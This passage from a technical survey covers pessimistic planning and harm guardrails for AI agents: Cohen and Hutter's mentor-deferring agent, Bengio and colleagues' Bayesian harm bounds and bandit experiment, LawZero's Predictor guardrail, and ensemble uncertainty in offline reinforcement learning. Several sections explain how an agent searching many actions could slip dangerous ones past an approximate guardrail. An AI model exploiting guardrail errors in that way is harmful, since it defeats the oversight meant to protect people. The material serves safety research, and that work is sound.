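Aryal and colleagues also tested the agent on Newcomb's problem, in which a predictor puts $10 in a closed box only if it predicts that the agent will not take a second box, which contains $1. The agent correctly took only the closed box when the predictor was more than 55 percent accurate, and both boxes when it was less accurate. The agent was given the payoffs and the accuracy in advance, so it had nothing to learn.

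The agent handles only problems with a finite number of outcomes and few hypotheses, and its regret still grows in proportion to the number of rounds. The problems are also stateless, meaning that no action affects the situation the agent faces next, so the tests don't include the long plans in which small errors in a world model build up.

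## Bayesian pessimism and upper bounds on the probability of harm

The infra-Bayesian agent in those tests planned against a list of worlds that its designers fixed in advance. Designers who are willing to assign probabilities to world models can instead use the posterior to choose the uncertainty set, so the set changes as data arrive.

Cohen and Hutter designed such an agent in 2020. It starts with a prior over a possibly infinite list of models, and their theorems assume that the true world is on the list. Each model can base its predictions on everything that has happened so far, so the agent can consider worlds that change over time and never return to the same state.

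At every step, the agent ranks the models by posterior probability and keeps the most probable ones until their combined probability exceeds a fixed threshold β. It then follows the policy with the highest worst-case value across these models. With posterior probabilities of 0.5, 0.3, 0.15, 0.04 and 0.01, a β of 0.9 keeps three models and a β of 0.98 keeps four. A β below 0.5 keeps only the most probable model, so the agent becomes an ordinary planner with a nominal model.

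A pessimistic agent has little reason to try anything new, so this one can hand a step over to a mentor, such as a human. To decide, it samples one world model and one model of the mentor from its posteriors and calculates how well that mentor would do in that world. It defers if the result beats its own worst-case value by more than a random margin, or if every policy has a worst-case value of zero, the lowest possible.

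Cohen and Hutter prove that the agent's policy eventually earns at least as much as the mentor's, on average, and that the probability of deferring falls to zero. The agent can also do better than its mentor. In one example, the mentor tosses a fair coin to choose between actions worth 1 and ½, and the agent learns to choose the better action more than half of the time, however high β is. These results hold only in the long run, and Cohen and Hutter give no bound on how long that takes. They note that regret bounds are impossible in general environments because of traps, which are mistakes that no later action can undo.

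### A twin for every event

The main safety theorem concerns events that have never happened. For any such event E, if β is close enough to 1, the agent will probably never cause the first occurrence of E. The designers don't have to describe E to the agent, or even think of it.

The proof uses a twin of the true world that makes exactly the same predictions until E happens and predicts zero reward forever after. Observations before E can't distinguish the two, so the ratio c of the twin's probability to the true world's stays constant until then. If c is 0.01 and the true world has a posterior probability of 0.2, the twin has a probability of 0.002.

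The models that the agent leaves out of its set have a combined probability of less than 1 − β, so a twin with a probability of 1 − β or more must be in the set. While the twin is in the set, any policy that would cause E at the current step has a worst-case value of zero. The agent will choose a policy with a higher worst-case value if there is one and otherwise defer to the mentor, so it doesn't cause E itself in either case.

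A plan to cause E *later* can still have a good worst-case value, because the twin predicts normal rewards until then. But the agent recalculates at every step, so it will refuse to take the action that would cause E. The mentor isn't restricted in this way, so the theorem protects against a catastrophe only if the mentor won't cause it.

If w is the prior probability of the true world, the probability that the agent never causes E for the first time is at least

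1 − (1 − β) / (c · w)

Suppose c is 0.01 and w is 0.001, so their product is 10⁻⁵. To be 99 percent safe, the agent needs 1 − β to be 10⁻⁷, which means it can ignore models only if their combined probability is less than one in ten million.

### Why the truth rarely loses much weight

The twin's probability is a fixed fraction of the true world's, so an unlucky run of observations could push both out of the set. The bound depends on a result about how often this happens.

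Suppose a coin is fair, but the agent assigns probability 0.5 to the coin being fair and 0.5 to it landing heads 90 percent of the time. After one toss, the posterior probability that the coin is fair is 0.36 if it lands heads and 0.83 if it lands tails. The inverses of these numbers, 2.8 and 1.2, average 2, which is the inverse of the prior probability, 0.5.

The same thing happens with any set of models. If the next observation is z, Bayes' rule gives

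1 / P(truth | z) = [ Σ P(j) · Pⱼ(z) ] / [ P(truth) · P_truth(z) ], summing over models j

To average this over z, we multiply by P_truth(z) and sum. P_truth(z) cancels, and the remaining probabilities sum to 1, which leaves 1 / P(truth). A quantity whose expected next value always equals its current value is called a martingale.

With a prior of 0.001, an asset priced at the inverse of the truth's posterior probability would start at 1,000. An investor could buy it and sell if the price ever reached 100,000. If the chance of that were more than 1 in 100, the investor would make a profit on average, which is impossible when the price is a martingale. So there is at least a 99 percent chance that the price stays below 100,000 forever, which means the truth's posterior probability stays above 10⁻⁵. The twin, which is a hundredth as probable, then stays above 10⁻⁷, the value of 1 − β in the example.

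### Which events a given β covers

Designers can use the theorem to choose a β for any particular event, but no single β works for every event. Many priors assign higher probability to models with shorter descriptions. If each extra bit of description halves a model's probability, a c of 0.01 corresponds to an event that takes about seven bits to describe. For an event that takes 100 bits, c is about 10⁻³⁰. With the same w, 99 percent safety would require a 1 − β of about 10⁻³⁵.

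A β chosen for one event also protects against every other event with an equal or higher c, because the twins for those events all stay in the set as long as the truth's posterior probability stays above 10⁻⁵. In the example, though, each of those twins has a prior probability of at least 10⁻⁵, and the prior probabilities of all models add up to 1, so fewer than 100,000 such twins can exist.

The event must also be simple enough for the agent's models to track. If the agent considers only models that run in polynomial time, for example, a program must be able to check about as quickly whether E has happened. Otherwise the twin might not be among those models.

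Cohen and Hutter point out that w is less of a problem than it seems, because the mentor can act alone for a while before the agent takes over. If the data from this period raise the truth's probability to 0.5, a 1 − β of 0.00005 is small enough for a c of 0.01. But these data can't change c unless the mentor causes E. If the mentor does, the rewards that follow refute the twin, because Cohen and Hutter assume that the true world never gives a reward of zero. Until the mentor causes E, the agent stays cautious about it however much else it learns, even if E is harmless.

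### Checking one action at a time

Pessimism can also serve as a check on a separate agent. The agent proposes an action, and a guardrail rejects it if the estimated probability of harm is too high. In *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?*, Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2024) look for an estimate that is unlikely to be lower than the true probability.

They compare the problem to consulting a committee. Each member has a different theory of the world, all the theories fit the data equally well, and one of them is correct. A majority vote could miss a danger that only the correct member foresees, but the committee's highest estimate of the probability of harm can't be lower than the correct member's. In practice, some theories fit the data much better than others, so the guardrail needs a rule for which ones to consider.

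When observations are independent and come from the same distribution, the guardrail can multiply each theory's posterior probability by the probability of harm it predicts. It then uses the prediction of the theory with the highest product.

| Theory | Posterior probability | Predicted probability of harm | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.6 | 0.1 | 0.06 |
| B | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.15 |
| C | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.09 |

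Here the estimate is 0.5, from Theory B. If A is the true theory, the estimate is safely above the true probability of 0.1. The general proof takes one line:

P(A) · harm(B) ≥ P(B) · harm(B) ≥ P(A) · harm(A)

The first step holds because A is the most probable theory, and the second because B has the highest product. Dividing by P(A) shows that B's prediction is at least as high as A's.

The proof applies only once the true theory has become the most probable one. If C were true, the estimate of 0.5 would be well below the true probability of 0.9. With independent data and a finite or countable list of distinct theories, the true theory is certain to eventually become and remain the most probable, but the theorem doesn't specify when. This can take a long time if the theories are similar. If a robot's true chance of a breakdown is 5 percent and a rival theory puts it at 4 percent, it typically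 takes about 3,800 trips for the odds in favor of the true theory to grow a hundredfold.

### Keeping a set of credible theories

An agent's data are not independent, because what it sees depends on what it has done. Some false theories may never lose their probability, as the twin worlds show, so the true theory may never become the most probable. But the martingale argument still applies. With probability at least 1 − δ, the posterior probability of the true theory never falls below δ · P(truth), where P(truth) is its prior probability.

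Bengio and colleagues show that this limit can nearly be reached. Suppose the true theory gives the first observation a probability of 1 percent, a false theory gives it 100 percent, and the two agree about everything afterwards. The observation occurs one time in a hundred, and when it does, the probability of the true theory falls from, say, 0.001 to almost exactly 0.00001, and no later data can restore it.

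One way to use the limit is to divide the highest product of posterior probability and predicted harm by δ · P(truth). This gives a valid bound, but often one too high to be useful. With 1,024 equally likely theories and a δ of 0.05, δ · P(truth) is about 0.00005. A single theory with a posterior probability of 0.01 and a predicted harm of 0.1 would then give a bound of about 20, even though no probability can exceed 1.

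A better method is to keep a set of credible theories and use the highest probability of harm that any of them predicts. The guardrail ranks the theories by posterior probability and keeps a theory if

its posterior probability ≥ α · (the total for that theory and all those ranked above it)

If five theories have probabilities 0.5, 0.3, 0.15, 0.04 and 0.01, and α is 0.1, the guardrail keeps the first three. It drops the fourth because 0.04 is less than a tenth of 0.99, the sum of the first four probabilities. An α of 1 keeps only the most probable theory. The set is finite whenever α is above 0.

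The total on the right is never more than 1, so the set contains every theory with a posterior probability of at least α. If

α < δ · P(truth)

then, with probability at least 1 − δ, the true theory is always in the set, and the highest estimate is never below the true probability of harm. This holds at every step and for every action at once. An agent therefore can't defeat the guardrail by searching through many actions for one whose harm the guardrail underestimates.

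With 1,024 equally likely theories and a δ of 0.05, α has to be below about 0.00005. In a real application, the prior on the true theory would usually be much smaller, and the designers wouldn't know its value because they don't know which theory is true.

### The exploding bandit

Bengio and colleagues tested these guardrails on a simulated bandit with 10 arms. Each arm has a random subset of ten possible features, and its average reward is the number of those features that are on a hidden list. The actual reward also includes random noise with a standard deviation of 1. If the reward exceeds a threshold, the bandit explodes and the episode ends.

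Each of the 1,024 possible lists of features that yield reward is a theory. The agent starts with all theories equally likely, updates on each reward, and tends to choose the arms it expects to yield the most. An episode lasts at most 25 steps and ends early if the guardrail rejects every arm. The researchers ran 10,000 episodes with each guardrail and tried several limits on the estimated probability of an explosion.

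| Guardrail | Estimate of harm | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Informed | The true theory's prediction | Almost no deaths with a strict limit, many with a limit of 0.1 |
| Averaging | The posterior average over all theories | No deaths with a strict limit; frequent deaths with looser ones, and generally less reward than the informed guardrail |
| Highest product | The prediction of the theory with the highest product of posterior and harm | Few deaths and little reward |
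| Credible set, α near 0 | The highest prediction in a large set | Few deaths and little reward, even with looser limits |
| Credible set, α near 1 | The highest prediction in a small set | Frequent deaths, and more reward up to a point |

Even the informed guardrail allows many deaths at a limit of 0.1, because the limit applies to each action separately. An agent that takes 25 actions, each with a 10 percent chance of an explosion, has a 93 percent chance of dying. To keep the risk for the whole episode below 5 percent, the limit for each action would have to be about 0.2 percent.

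Raising α let the agent take more risks and earn more. With a limit of 0.1, however, very high values of α reduced the total reward, because early deaths left less time to earn it. At intermediate values, the credible-set guardrail performed much like simple averaging. It sometimes had more deaths and less reward, and sometimes the opposite, so the experiment doesn't show that pessimism offers a better trade-off than averaging.

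The first step shows why a low α is so restrictive. All 1,024 theories are still equally likely, so a guardrail with a low enough α keeps them all, including the theory that every feature adds 1 to the average reward. Under that theory, an arm with five features has an average reward of 5, which is above the explosion threshold of about 4, so the guardrail must treat the arm as likely to explode. About 62 percent of possible arms have at least five features, and many of the others also count as too dangerous. The guardrail can therefore end the episode before the agent has learned anything about which features add reward.

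A high α can instead exclude the true theory. When theories are tied, the rule keeps at most 1/α theories. With an α of 0.1, the guardrail begins with only ten of the 1,024 theories, and the chance that the true one is among them is about 1 percent.

The researchers also checked how often the credible-set estimate was at least as high as the true probability of harm, using an agent that chose arms at random. In this bandit, the theorem gives no guarantee once α reaches 1/1,024. For larger values of α, the estimate was high enough much more often than the theorem guaranteed. But the good overall results came from less dangerous actions, and when the true probability of an explosion was 0.5, a guardrail with a large α usually underestimated it.

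An overall success rate can therefore hide the errors that matter. It would be even more misleading for a reward-seeking agent, because the arms with the highest rewards are also the most likely to explode.

### Finding a theory worth worrying about

A computer can update the probabilities of 1,024 theories exactly, but it can't do so for every theory of the real world. Cohen and Hutter say their agent is tractable only when the class of models is very simple. Their algorithm considers every possible future up to a fixed horizon. With γ = 0.9, estimating values to within 0.01 requires looking 44 steps ahead. If each step has only two possible actions, two observations and two rewards, there are about 5 × 10³⁹ futures.

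Bengio and colleagues suggest amortized inference, which means training a neural network to estimate posterior probabilities so that it can answer quickly at run time. *Bounding the probability of harm from an AI to create a guardrail*, a separate article by Bengio, argues that such estimates can approach the true posterior as computing power grows, without needing ever more data. If so, more computing power could make the guardrail safer as well as the agent more capable. But designers can't tell from convergence in the limit how large the error is with the computer they have. More computing power also can't reveal a danger that the exact posterior would miss.

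For each proposed action, the guardrail must then find the credible theory that gives the highest probability of harm. The theorem may require it to consider theories with a probability of only 0.00005. If the guardrail drew theories at random from the posterior, it would need about 60,000 draws to have a 95 percent chance of finding a particular theory with that probability. For a theory with a probability of 10⁻⁷, like the twin in the earlier example, it would need about 30 million draws.

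Bengio and colleagues propose training a network to steer the search toward plausible theories that predict harm. They also suggest using partial theories, much as people imagine what could go wrong without describing the whole world. Either approach could make the search much faster. But if an incomplete search misses the one credible theory that predicts a disaster, it underestimates the probability of harm, and the output gives no sign of the mistake.

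Approximation also weakens the protection against an agent that searches for loopholes. The theorem covers every action at once, but only with the exact posterior and the true maximum over the credible set. If an approximate guardrail catches 99.9 percent of dangerous actions, with independent errors, an agent that proposes 1,000 dangerous actions has a 63 percent chance of getting at least one past it. Bengio and colleagues list this as an open problem. Planners have the same problem with an ordinary world model, except that here the agent can exploit errors in the guardrail instead of errors in the model.

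### LawZero's guardrail

LawZero, an AI safety organization that Bengio founded, is developing Scientist AI, a system built around a Predictor that estimates the probability that a statement is true. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) makes a theoretical case that such a system would be safe and describes how it could act as a guardrail.

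Training would push the Predictor toward the Bayesian posterior for a fixed set of data. Most of the data would record that someone *said* something, so that the Predictor has to judge separately whether it is true. Training would never reward the Predictor for what happens after it answers. This is meant to produce honest predictions from a system with no goals of its own.

Before the system releases an answer, the guardrail estimates the probability of a specified harm H if it releases the answer and if it withholds it. It then calculates

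increase = logit P(H | release) − logit P(H | withhold), where logit(p) = ln( p / (1 − p) )

and withholds the answer if the increase reaches a set threshold. An answer that doubles a small risk raises the log-odds by about 0.7, whether the risk goes from 0.1 to 0.2 percent or from 1 to 2 percent.

This comparison keeps the guardrail from rejecting every answer because of an unavoidable danger. If H has a 30 percent chance of happening whatever the system does, a guardrail that allows a total risk of only 10 percent would reject every answer. LawZero's guardrail would reject only answers that make H more likely. The comparison assumes withholding an answer is the safe option.

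The guardrail also averages the probability of harm over the posterior instead of taking it from the most pessimistic theory. Suppose a theory with a posterior probability of 0.001 predicts certain disaster and all others predict no harm. The average risk is 0.1 percent, whereas a credible-set guardrail with an α below 0.001 would put the risk at 100 percent. Averaging is less likely to paralyze the system, and it avoids a difficult search for the most pessimistic theory at run time.

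However, the average is a much weaker bound on the true risk. It is at least as large as the true theory's posterior probability times the harm that theory predicts, so dividing it by δ · P(truth) gives a valid bound. With 1,024 equally likely theories and a δ of 0.05, a guardrail meant to keep the true probability of harm below 10 percent would have to reject any action with an average risk above about 0.0005 percent. LawZero's proposal instead relies on conservative thresholds and withholding answers when the Predictor is very uncertain.

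Its main theorem deals with errors in the Predictor. A Predictor counts as dangerous if its answers, after passing through the guardrail, would raise the log-odds of H by more than an acceptable amount in total, according to the exact posterior. The theorem sorts all possible Predictors into bands with similar training losses. Let R be the largest share of dangerous Predictors in any band before training, and let C be the most that training can multiply this share within a band. Then, at every stage of training,

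probability of a dangerous Predictor ≤ C · R

If at most one Predictor in a million is dangerous in each band and training multiplies that fraction by at most 100, the chance of ending up with a dangerous one is at most 1 in 10,000. The proof only averages over the bands, so the strength of the result depends on whether C and R are small.

Bengio and colleagues argue that R is small because serious harm usually requires many coordinated mistakes. They imagine a mental-health chatbot that could seriously harm 100 users only if the guardrail wrongly approved 100 critical messages to each of them. If each of these 10,000 mistakes had an independent probability of 1 percent, the probability of making them all would be 10⁻²⁰⁰⁰⁰. They argue that C is small because training never rewards a Predictor for causing harm, and so does not particularly favor dangerous Predictors.

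The chatbot calculation is only an illustration, and the theorem doesn't assume independence. But errors in neural networks often have a common cause. If the Predictor misclassified one kind of manipulation, it might approve all 10,000 messages for the same reason, and the chance of that could be close to 1 percent. The paper acknowledges that its argument for a small R is weaker if the relevant errors tend to occur together. It also notes that nobody can calculate C or R directly. Experiments could show that R is too large, but couldn't prove that it is small enough. The paper reports no experiments.

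Even a perfect Predictor might not make the system safe, because small increases in risk can accumulate. If 1,000 answers each raised the log-odds by 0.01, and the increases added up, a one-in-a-million risk would become a risk of about 2 percent. Bengio and colleagues must therefore also assume that the guardrail would keep the total increase acceptable if it used the exact posterior. They suggest giving the system a fixed risk budget to divide among its answers, but leave the details to future work.

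The theorem measures safety relative to the posterior, whereas the 2024 bounds concern the true probability of harm. A hazard that the data don't reveal could therefore cause harm without making the Predictor "dangerous" in the theorem's sense. The theorem also excludes adversarial queries. An agent that searches for harmful actions the Predictor wrongly rates as safe could combine scattered errors into a harmful plan, even if training did nothing to coordinate those errors.

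## Whether ensembles know where a learned model is wrong

Bengio and colleagues could calculate an exact posterior for their bandit because it had only 1,024 theories. Nobody can do this for every possible setting of a large neural network's weights. Researchers usually train a few networks instead and treat ensemble disagreement, the spread of the networks' predictions, as a sign that the model is unreliable.

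### From disagreement to a penalty

Much of this work is in offline reinforcement learning, where an agent learns only from a fixed set of recorded experience. In a typical ensemble, three to seven networks each take a state and an action and output a normal distribution over the next state and the reward. The networks share an architecture and most or all of their data, but start from different random weights and train on the examples in different orders. Training brings their predictions close together where data are plentiful, but it doesn't constrain them where data are missing, so they tend to differ there.

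Suppose three networks predict that a robot will end up 1.0, 1.2 and 1.7 meters from a wall, each with a standard deviation of 0.1. We can summarize their uncertainty in several ways:

- The largest gap between any two predictions is 0.7.
- The ensemble standard deviation, which combines the spread of the predictions with the randomness that each network predicts, is √(0.087 + 0.01) = 0.31.
- The largest standard deviation that any single network predicts is 0.1.

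In offline planning, one approach is to subtract a penalty from the reward. Yu, Thomas and colleagues (2020), in *MOPO*, replace r(s, a) with

r(s, a) − λ · u(s, a)

where u estimates the model's error and λ sets the weight of the penalty. Their practical version uses the third measure for u. The penalty in the example would therefore be the same if all three networks predicted 1.2 meters, so one of the best-known ensemble methods doesn't directly penalize disagreement at all.

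*MOReL* (Kidambi and colleagues, 2020) uses a threshold instead. If a state-action pair counts as unknown, the model sends the agent to an extra state called HALT, which has a large negative reward and no exit. *A Survey on Offline Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2023) describes the practical version, in which a pair is unknown if the largest gap between any two networks' predictions exceeds the threshold. Yu and colleagues point out that a penalty lets a policy take a few risky actions and return to familiar states, whereas HALT ends the run.

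Both methods simplify worst-case planning. *MOReL* in effect gives the uncertainty set a radius of zero where the networks agree and lets the adversary choose any transition where they disagree. A penalty replaces the inner minimum of the robust Bellman equation, so the planner can use an ordinary algorithm.

### The inequality behind the guarantee

Let P̂ be the learned model, P₀ the true world and V(s) the value of policy π in the true world, starting from state s. For each state and action, define the model's error as

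G(s, a) = average V(s′) under P̂ − average V(s′) under P₀

Now imagine a run whose first t transitions come from the model and the rest from the true world. With t = 0, its expected value is the true value of π, and as t grows it approaches the value that the model predicts. Moving one more transition from the true world to the model changes the expected value by γᵗ⁺¹ times the average of G at that step. Adding up all the changes gives

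R(π, P̂) − R(π, P₀) = expected sum over t of γᵗ · γG(sₜ, aₜ), with states and actions drawn from the model

If λu(s, a) ≥ γG(s, a) for every state and action, the penalties add up to at least the difference between the value under the learned model and the true value, so the penalized value is never higher than the true value.

Suppose the delivery robot's chance of breaking down when it drives fast is 0.05 in the model and 0.30 in reality. The true value of a working robot that always drives fast is 27.0, so γG is 0.9 · 0.25 · 27.0 = 6.1. Subtracting 6.1 from the reward of 10 lowers the predicted value from 69.0 to the true value of 27.0.

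A planner can't calculate this penalty, because it depends on the true value, but it can use an upper bound. No value exceeds 10/(1 − γ) = 100, so if the planner is also given that the breakdown chance may be wrong by up to 0.25, a penalty of 0.9 · 0.25 · 100 = 22.5 is large enough. This penalty lowers the guaranteed value to −86, far below the true 27. For careful driving, where the chance may be wrong by only 0.01, the guaranteed value is 52, so the planner still makes the same choice as the robust planner.

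Yu and colleagues prove that, with a valid u, the chosen policy's true return is at least that of any other policy minus twice the other policy's expected penalties. The policy that collected the data should have small penalties, so the chosen policy should perform about as well as it or better. An overly large u preserves the lower bound but weakens this second guarantee.

The proof assumes that u is valid. Yu and colleagues acknowledge that their practical u "lacks theoretical guarantees", and they treat λ as a tunable setting. In their tests on D4RL, a standard set of offline tasks with simulated robots, the penalized method beat the unpenalized version on 11 of 12 datasets.

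### Errors that disagreement can rank

A common view is that ensemble members disagree more where the model's error is larger, outside the training data. *Regularized Offline Policy Optimization with Posterior Hybrid Bayesian Belief* (2026) describes disagreement and error in that region as "typically highly correlated".

Lu, Ball and colleagues (2021), in *Revisiting Design Choices in Offline Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, tested how well ensemble-based penalties track model error on two simulated robots, HalfCheetah and Hopper. They first measured the ensembles' errors on data that other policies had collected. Then they trained policies without a penalty, picked the five whose value the model overestimated most, and replayed their model-generated steps in the simulator. The table gives rank correlations between each penalty and the actual error, where 1 means the same order and 0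 means no relation.

| Penalty | HalfCheetah, other policies' data | HalfCheetah, exploited model | Hopper, other policies' data | Hopper, exploited model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ensemble standard deviation | 0.82 | 0.61 | 0.79 | 0.79 |
| Largest gap between networks (*MOReL*) | 0.79 | 0.58 | 0.77 | 0.75 |
| Largest predicted standard deviation (*MOPO*) | 0.78 | 0.58 | 0.71 | 0.73 |
| One network against the rest (KL divergence) | 0.03 | −0.02 | 0.11 | 0.22 |

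The first three penalties are informative even when a policy has exploited the model, though much less so for HalfCheetah. Lu and colleagues also found that errors in a long imagined run often come in spikes instead of building up steadily. The ensemble standard deviation detected the largest 1 percent of errors with an average precision of 0.25. This means that roughly one alarm in four was correct, compared with the one in a hundred expected from guessing.

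A high rank correlation between disagreement and error isn't enough to guarantee the lower bound. If disagreement were always a tenth of the error, the correlation would be perfect and a larger λ would make up the difference. But if the networks agree on a wrong prediction, disagreement is zero, and no λ can make the penalty large enough.

### Confident predictions from images

In those tests, each robot's state was a short list of numbers, such as joint angles and speeds. The results are worse in more recent studies of latent world models, which compress camera images.

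In *Biased Dreams*, Berger, Frauenknecht and colleagues (2026) studied the type of model used in Dreamer, an agent that learns from imagined experience. They trained five extra networks to predict the next latent state, then compared the networks' disagreement with errors in the robot's predicted body position over 50 imagined steps. In runs that began in unfamiliar states, disagreement started high but soon fell to the level seen in runs from familiar states, while the position error kept growing. The model also overestimated rewards.

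Berger and colleagues propose that imagined runs drift back toward situations that were common in training, whether or not the real robot would end up there. The networks agree about those situations, so disagreement falls. If the trained agent also did well in those situations, the model predicts too much reward. The evidence for the drift comes mostly from two-dimensional plots, and they call that part qualitative. By contrast, a comparable ensemble whose state was an ordinary list of numbers made unstable predictions in unfamiliar situations, and its disagreement stayed high.

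In *The Intervention Gap in Latent World Models*, Vakalis (2026) measured how well disagreement ranked errors on the Cheetah task. For five networks that shared a fixed image encoder, the rank correlation was 0.678 when the actions came from a policy trained for the task, but 0.027, indistinguishable from zero, when the actions were random. The correlation also varied between types of model, from 0.776 for TD-MPC2 to 0.417 for LeWorldModel.

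Vakalis found that adding a measure of how far a prediction lies from the training data slightly improved the ranking for the models on which the combined score was developed. The addition made the ranking slightly worse for the other two types of model.

These two studies mostly varied how familiar a situation was. Khan and Šiljak (2026), in *Nothing to Disagree About*, also changed the physics. They trained three networks for DINO-WM, one of the models that Tian and colleagues tested, on a task where a robot pushes a T-shaped block. In familiar conditions, the rank correlation between the networks' disagreement and their errors in the block's position was 0.56 one step ahead, but only 0.22 by the fifteenth imagined step.

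Khan and Šiljak then altered the simulated world partway through a run. The table compares each altered run with an otherwise identical unaltered one. The last column gives the difference between the predicted and actual image features, which the robot can measure only after it has acted.

| Change | Error in position | Disagreement | Surprise after the fact |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slippery floor | × 2.79 | × 0.77 | × 2.08 |
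| More friction between robot and block | × 1.45 | × 1.07 | × 1.30 |
| Sudden shove of the block | × 11.2 | × 1.00 | × 5.08 |

No forecast could have predicted the shove, but two steps later, when the networks' input images showed the displaced block, their disagreement had fallen to 0.74 times its usual level. An alarm that went off in 5 percent of normal runs went off in only 2 percent of runs on the slippery floor. Disagreement rose most, by 13 percent, when the researchers changed the lighting but not the physics.

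The ensemble was small, its networks had received about 5 percent of the training steps of the released DINO-WM model, and the study covered a single task. Better-trained networks might have different alarm rates, but Khan and Šiljak found evidence that the rates have a cause that more training may not remove.

### Why the networks can be wrong together

On the original floor, the block moves only while the robot is pushing it. The current image and the action therefore almost determine what happens next, so a network can predict well without using the block's earlier motion. On a slippery floor, the block keeps sliding after the push, so the network also needs its earlier motion to predict well.

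Khan and Šiljak replaced the earlier images in the networks' input with copies of the current one, which removed all signs of motion. Even on the slippery floor, this changed the prediction error by less than 3 percent. The released model behaved the same way. None of the networks used the evidence that could have revealed the change, so there was no reason for their predictions to differ because of it. Khan and Šiljak expect varying the networks' starting weights more wouldn't help, though they didn't test a more diverse ensemble.

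Networks can also share an error because they all learn from the same mistaken data, such as the wrong positions in the Wall dataset, or because they share an image encoder that discards some detail. Networks with similar architectures also tend to fill gaps in the data in similar ways. Disagreement measures only the part of the error that differs between networks.

The more plans a planner searches, the more the error shared by all the networks can inflate the winning plan's score. Suppose every plan has a true value of 0. Five networks share a normally distributed error in each plan's value with a standard deviation of 1, and each network also has its own independent error with a standard deviation of 0.3. A worst-case planner scores each plan by the lowest of the five predictions. The highest-scoring of 100 plans still gets about 2.2, and the highest-scoring of a million gets about 4.6.

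Using the minimum prediction reduces the estimate by only about 0.35 on average, because the networks differ so little. They disagree no more about the winning plan than about the others, but the error they share grows with the size of the search. A λ that is large enough for a small search can therefore be too small for a large one. The five networks form an uncertainty set that does not cover the true model.

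Disagreement among an ensemble's networks can still catch errors they don't share, but using it as a measure of danger is risky. In *Learning from World Feedback*, Wang (2026) simulated a robot that had to reach a goal among moving obstacles it could only partly observe. Penalizing disagreement raised the collision rate from 26 to 34 percent. Using a small network trained on past collisions instead cut the rate to 14 percent, and a penalty based on the predicted distance to the nearest obstacle cut it to 1 percent.

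With 200 runs per setting, the rise to 34 percent may partly be chance, but the penalty clearly didn't make the robot safe. This is consistent with the lower bound, because apart from the penalty, the planner's objective counted only the distance to the goal, and even a perfect bound on that objective wouldn't have covered collisions. Disagreement had a correlation of only 0.11 with collisions. It can be low even before a crash, since the models may all confidently predict the crash. Wang didn't report the correlation between disagreement and the model's errors.

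### Other estimates of the model's error

A Bayesian neural network replaces the handful of networks with a probability distribution over all possible weights. An exact posterior would include every setting that fits the data reasonably well, not just the few that training found. But it would give a reliable u only if some setting described the true world and the prior gave that setting enough probability. In practice, the posterior is also an approximation, and Lu and colleagues note that ensembles generally outperform variational methods, a common way to approximate it.

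*Regularized Offline Policy Optimization with Posterior Hybrid Bayesian Belief* treats the whole dynamics model as uncertain instead of adding a separate penalty for each transition. This lets the planner account for how one wrong assumption affects long-term reward. The method still depends on which models its distribution includes.

A Gaussian process comes closer to providing the inequality. It predicts an unknown function from nearby data points, and a formula called a kernel specifies how quickly the function can vary. If the true function is as smooth as the kernel assumes, then with high probability the error is at most a known multiple of the predicted standard deviation at all points simultaneously, and that multiple can serve as λ.

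The standard deviation depends heavily on the assumed smoothness. With a common kernel and a single exact data point, the standard deviation one length scale away is 80 percent of its value without any data. If the designer doubles the length scale, it falls to 47 percent at the same point with the same data. With a fixed kernel, the standard deviation also depends only on where the data points lie and not on their outcomes, so it wouldn't change if the floor became slippery. Lu and colleagues add that methods of this kind are harder to scale than neural networks.

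Conformal calibration uses past errors to choose λ and needs no assumption about the model. The designer takes, say, 999 transitions that weren't used in training, divides the model's actual error on each by the estimated error u, and sets λ to the 950th smallest ratio. For a new transition from the same source, the actual error is then at most λu with at least 95 percent probability. This guarantee holds even if u is a poor estimate, though λ may then be very large.

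But a planner searches for transitions with high predicted value rather than drawing them from the same source. It is most likely to find them among the 5 percent whose errors are underestimated.

Khan and Šiljak describe a proposal by Cao and Bansal to calibrate the surprise that a robot measures after each step. In the tests with the block, surprise rose after every change listed in the table, including the slippery floor. A robot could use this rise as a signal to stop and replan, but the planner can't use it to decide which imagined action to avoid, because surprise can only be measured after the robot acts.

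### Failure with a perfect model

If penalties work by covering the model's errors, a planner with a perfect model shouldn't need them. In *The Edge-of-Reach Problem in Offline Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Sims, Lu and colleagues (2024) tested this by replacing the learned model with the true simulator, which reduced the errors and penalties to zero and left everything else the same. The score fell by more than 80 percent on five of nine D4RL datasets. On one dataset for a walking robot, it dropped from 87.7 to 7.2, on a scale where a random policy scores 0 and an expert about 100.

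The cause is how these methods learn values. To limit the buildup of errors, they simulate only short runs of k steps, each starting from a recorded state. They then adjust the value of each state that a run continues from toward the reward plus γ times the value of the next state. Some states can be reached only on the last step, under any policy. The methods use the values of these "edge-of-reach" states to adjust others, but never adjust the edge-of-reach values themselves, because no run continues from those states.

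Suppose B is the state just before such an edge state, and the value network always rates the edge state 5 percent higher than B. With γ = 0.99, each update sets

V(B) = r + 0.99 · 1.05 · V(B) ≈ r + 1.04 · V(B)

so the value grows without limit. The agent then steers toward the edge, where no experience ever corrects the estimate. In a simple two-dimensional test, Sims and colleagues prevented the collapse by supplying correct values for the edge states alone, which made up 0.4 percent of the states used in training.

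They argue that this problem, not model exploitation, caused most of the failures on D4RL. When they trained without a penalty, estimated values exploded. The model's rewards would have had to be exaggerated to around 100 million to explain this, but they stayed below 10 and were no higher than the true ones.

Penalties help anyway because edge-of-reach states tend to lie far from the data, where the ensemble's uncertainty is also high. Sims and colleagues found that the usual penalties correlate with uncertainty about the value of a state. Their method, RAVL, trains several value networks and uses the lowest estimate. It performed well with both the learned and the perfect model without penalizing uncertainty about the dynamics.

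The higher scores in *MOPO* are therefore weak evidence that its penalty covers the model's errors. The edge-of-reach problem does not affect the proof in *MOPO*, which assumes that the planner solves the penalized problem completely instead of learning from short runs. It also does not affect the correlations that Lu and colleagues measured, because they compared predictions directly with the simulator. It does not explain the failures on Wall, where CEM scored complete plans without a learned value function.

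Sims and colleagues note that inaccurate dynamics are a separate problem, which may matter more in tasks that are harder to model than those in D4RL. Their criticism also applies to methods that train the model as an adversary instead of estimating its uncertainty, if those methods learn values from the same kind of short runs.

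## Training a world model to be the planner's adversary

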